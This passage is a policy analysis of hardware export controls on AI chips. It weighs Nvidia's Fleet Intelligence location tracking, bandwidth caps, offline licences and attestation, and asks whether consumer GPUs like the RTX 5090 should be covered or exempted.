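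Fleet Intelligence runs on the server rather than in the chip. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program collects data about the GPUs without changing anything and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, with cryptographic attestation on the last two. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location partly from communication delays, much like the landmark method.

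The software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but that figure is weak evidence about smuggling, because anyone hiding chips won't install the program. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also planned physical inspections but hadn't disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

Consumer cards seem to be outside the scheme. The RTX 5090 belongs to the Blackwell generation, but the reports describe only data-centre GPUs, and the requirement applies to cloud companies. It doesn't cover a refitting plant in China, a gamer in Malaysia, or a company that builds a private cluster from RTX 5090s, unless that company rents out computing power as a neocloud.

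### Should consumer cards carry these controls?

Most proposals for controls on each chip are meant for data centres. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, mainly considers mechanisms built into data-centre hardware. It recommends rewarding manufacturers that install them by exempting their exports from new restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar arrangement and lists fixed sets, bandwidth limits and offline licences among the features that could qualify.

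The main reason is scale. O'Gara and colleagues point out that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them affect few other people. They also think governing the handful of companies at the frontier is more feasible and desirable than governing start-ups and academics. They do mention customers who connected large numbers of gaming cards for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms. They think chip companies might want to monitor such use themselves, so that they can keep selling different products to different customers.

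*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues most directly for leaving consumer cards out. It proposes adding a protected processor to AI chips so that countries could verify, or automatically enforce, rules they have agreed on. It concludes that consumer cards could probably be exempt, for these reasons:

- States and large companies would mostly not use consumer cards, because intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would soon notice large clusters.
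- There probably aren't enough consumer cards for a large stockpile, and a buyer who took a growing share of them would become more conspicuous.
- Criminals and other small groups could get enough cards to adapt or run models. But if the protected chips also kept the most powerful models secure, these groups would have nothing very dangerous to run.
- Recalling the cards already sold would be impractical, so controls on new ones would do little to stop small groups.

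The exemption has two conditions. Governments would have to make reasonable efforts to limit how useful the cards are for large-scale computing, and they would have to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. An aggregation cap is one way to meet the first condition. In this proposal, the cap makes it safer to exempt consumer cards from the controls that data-centre chips would carry.

Events in 2026 have weakened the first reason. The paper adds that, for legal and practical reasons, big companies don't take advantage of the low price of consumer cards even now. Since the paper was written, Chinese technology companies have reportedly bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in one year.

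The argument about numbers holds for frontier training, but mid-sized training would need only about 1 per cent of the top GeForce cards in use on Steam. This matters less to the paper's argument, which mainly concerns the most powerful models of the day, than to a regulator who wants to slow mid-sized training.

The third reason assumes that powerful models stay behind protected chips, but companies already publish capable models that anyone can download.

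For the second condition, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests asking distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. The chance of catching at least one false sale is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that inspectors check any given false sale and recognise it as false, and *n* is the number of false sales. Suppose inspectors check one sale in 1,000 and recognise one false document in ten, so that *p* is 0.0001. A developer who bought 30,000 cards through false sales would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught, but one who bought 1,000 would have a chance of less than 10 per cent.

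This check would barely affect gamers, would require no change to the cards, and would catch the buyers a cap targets. But it depends on honest distributors, and many RTX 5090s reach China outside Nvidia's official channels.

The paper also suggests a small tax on cards that can run any software or have fast networking. Most consumers would then buy something closer to a games console, on which it is difficult to run arbitrary programs. The tax could discourage fast links without banning them, so a laboratory that needed them could pay it. It would need the same definition of bandwidth as a legal cap and the same way of measuring it.

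### The options side by side

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of opponent that a hardware control may face. The first won't spend much and fears being caught. The second will spend a lot but still wants to hide it. The third, and the hardest to stop, will spend a lot and doesn't care about being caught. Most gamers, if they count as opponents at all, belong to the first group. A Chinese plant that moves RTX 5090 processors onto new boards on an industrial scale is closer to the third.

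The table compares the options for consumer cards. It assumes that a manufacturer builds each control properly, which nobody has yet done on a GeForce card.

| | Plain bandwidth cut | Fixed set | Offline licence | Location check | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim served | Slows training that exchanges data often | Limits the size of a fast cluster | Limits all work, even on one card | Detects cards in the wrong country | Proves which chip and firmware are in use |
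| Does it need the owner's cooperation? | No | No | Yes, to get new licences | Yes, to connect the card | Yes, to send reports |
| What others learn about the owner | Nothing | Nothing, except when a chip needs replacing | Which cards need licences and how much they work | The card's rough location | The card's identity and software |
| Resistance to modification | Strong in the chip, weak in the driver | One broken chip per set may be enough | The owner has to break every card, unless a shared flaw opens them all | Fails if the owner can copy the key | Fails if the owner can copy the key |
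| Effect on cards already sold | None if it sits in the chip | None | Possible through firmware, if owners install it | Possible only on cards with a protected key | Possible only on cards with a protected key |
| Cost to ordinary users | Slower work on several cards, and slower games if it covers main memory | Trouble adding or replacing a card | Renewals and the risk of losing the use of the card | An internet connection and false alarms | Small, unless programs reject altered cards |

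Firmware licensing looks like the only option that could reach the millions of cards already in use, but few owners would willingly install an update that could disable their card. Nvidia could make new drivers incompatible with the old firmware, so gamers would eventually have to update to play new games. But developers training models, the intended target, don't need new games and could keep the old driver for years.

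### Can a cap replace controls on each card?

The case for replacing built-in controls with a cap is that a cap needs no register of cards or identity checks. A licence issuer has to know which cards exist and decide whose licences to renew. The top GeForce cards on Steam alone have between 2.0 and 3.4 million owners, most of whom want to play games. A cap avoids this work because it treats every card the same.

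A cap also needs no contact with a server. A capped card would still work after its manufacturer had gone out of business, in a laboratory with no internet connection, or in a country that had fallen out with the United States, and nobody could switch it off remotely. O'Gara and colleagues themselves warn that regulators with too much information about chips, and too much power to restrict them, could misuse both.

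Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence could protect most gamers' privacy by identifying only the card and setting an allowance that normal play would rarely use up. But an issuer that knows only device numbers can't tell a developer's cluster from thousands of keen players, so protecting privacy this way makes the developer harder to find.

A plain bandwidth cut has no secrets to steal. A licensing scheme depends on a signing key, and anyone who stole it could issue licences for every card of that type. The 2022 theft of Nvidia's source code shows that the risk is real, although a well-run issuer would keep its key offline. A fixed set carries an intermediate risk because its chips hold their own keys.

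The first argument against using a cap in place of built-in controls is that a cap has no effect on a single card. It therefore doesn't prevent smuggling, or much of the serving that Chinese buyers seem to want the cards for. A licence could restrict serving, and a location check could at least reveal that the cards were in the wrong country. No change to the bandwidth limit would let a cap do either.

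Supporters of a cap could answer that it was never meant to do those things, and that exporters and customs officers should deal with smuggling. That defence is fair if the only aim is to slow training, but supporters who make it also concede that a cap can't replace a location check when the concern is where the cards are.

Low-communication training is a more serious objection because it makes the cap less effective at its main task, and the cap will weaken further if developers improve these methods. A licence isn't affected, because it counts the same amount of computing however the developer arranges it. Scattered training does seem to need extra computing, which helps the case for a cap, but a developer with a good network between machines can avoid much of it for mid-sized runs.

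A cap built into the chip also stays the same for the life of the card, even if the government later finds it too strict or too loose. A licence issuer can change the allowance from month to month. The adjustable cap can be changed too, but only if the card has an identity and someone has the authority to change its limit, so it shares the main drawbacks of licensing.

The same trade-off appears when a government wants to spare legitimate users. A laboratory with eight consumer cards would lose a lot under a strict cap. To exempt it, the government would need to know who the laboratory is, which cards it owns, and how to lift the limit on those cards alone. Each exemption would bring back part of the registration and identity checks that the cap was meant to avoid.
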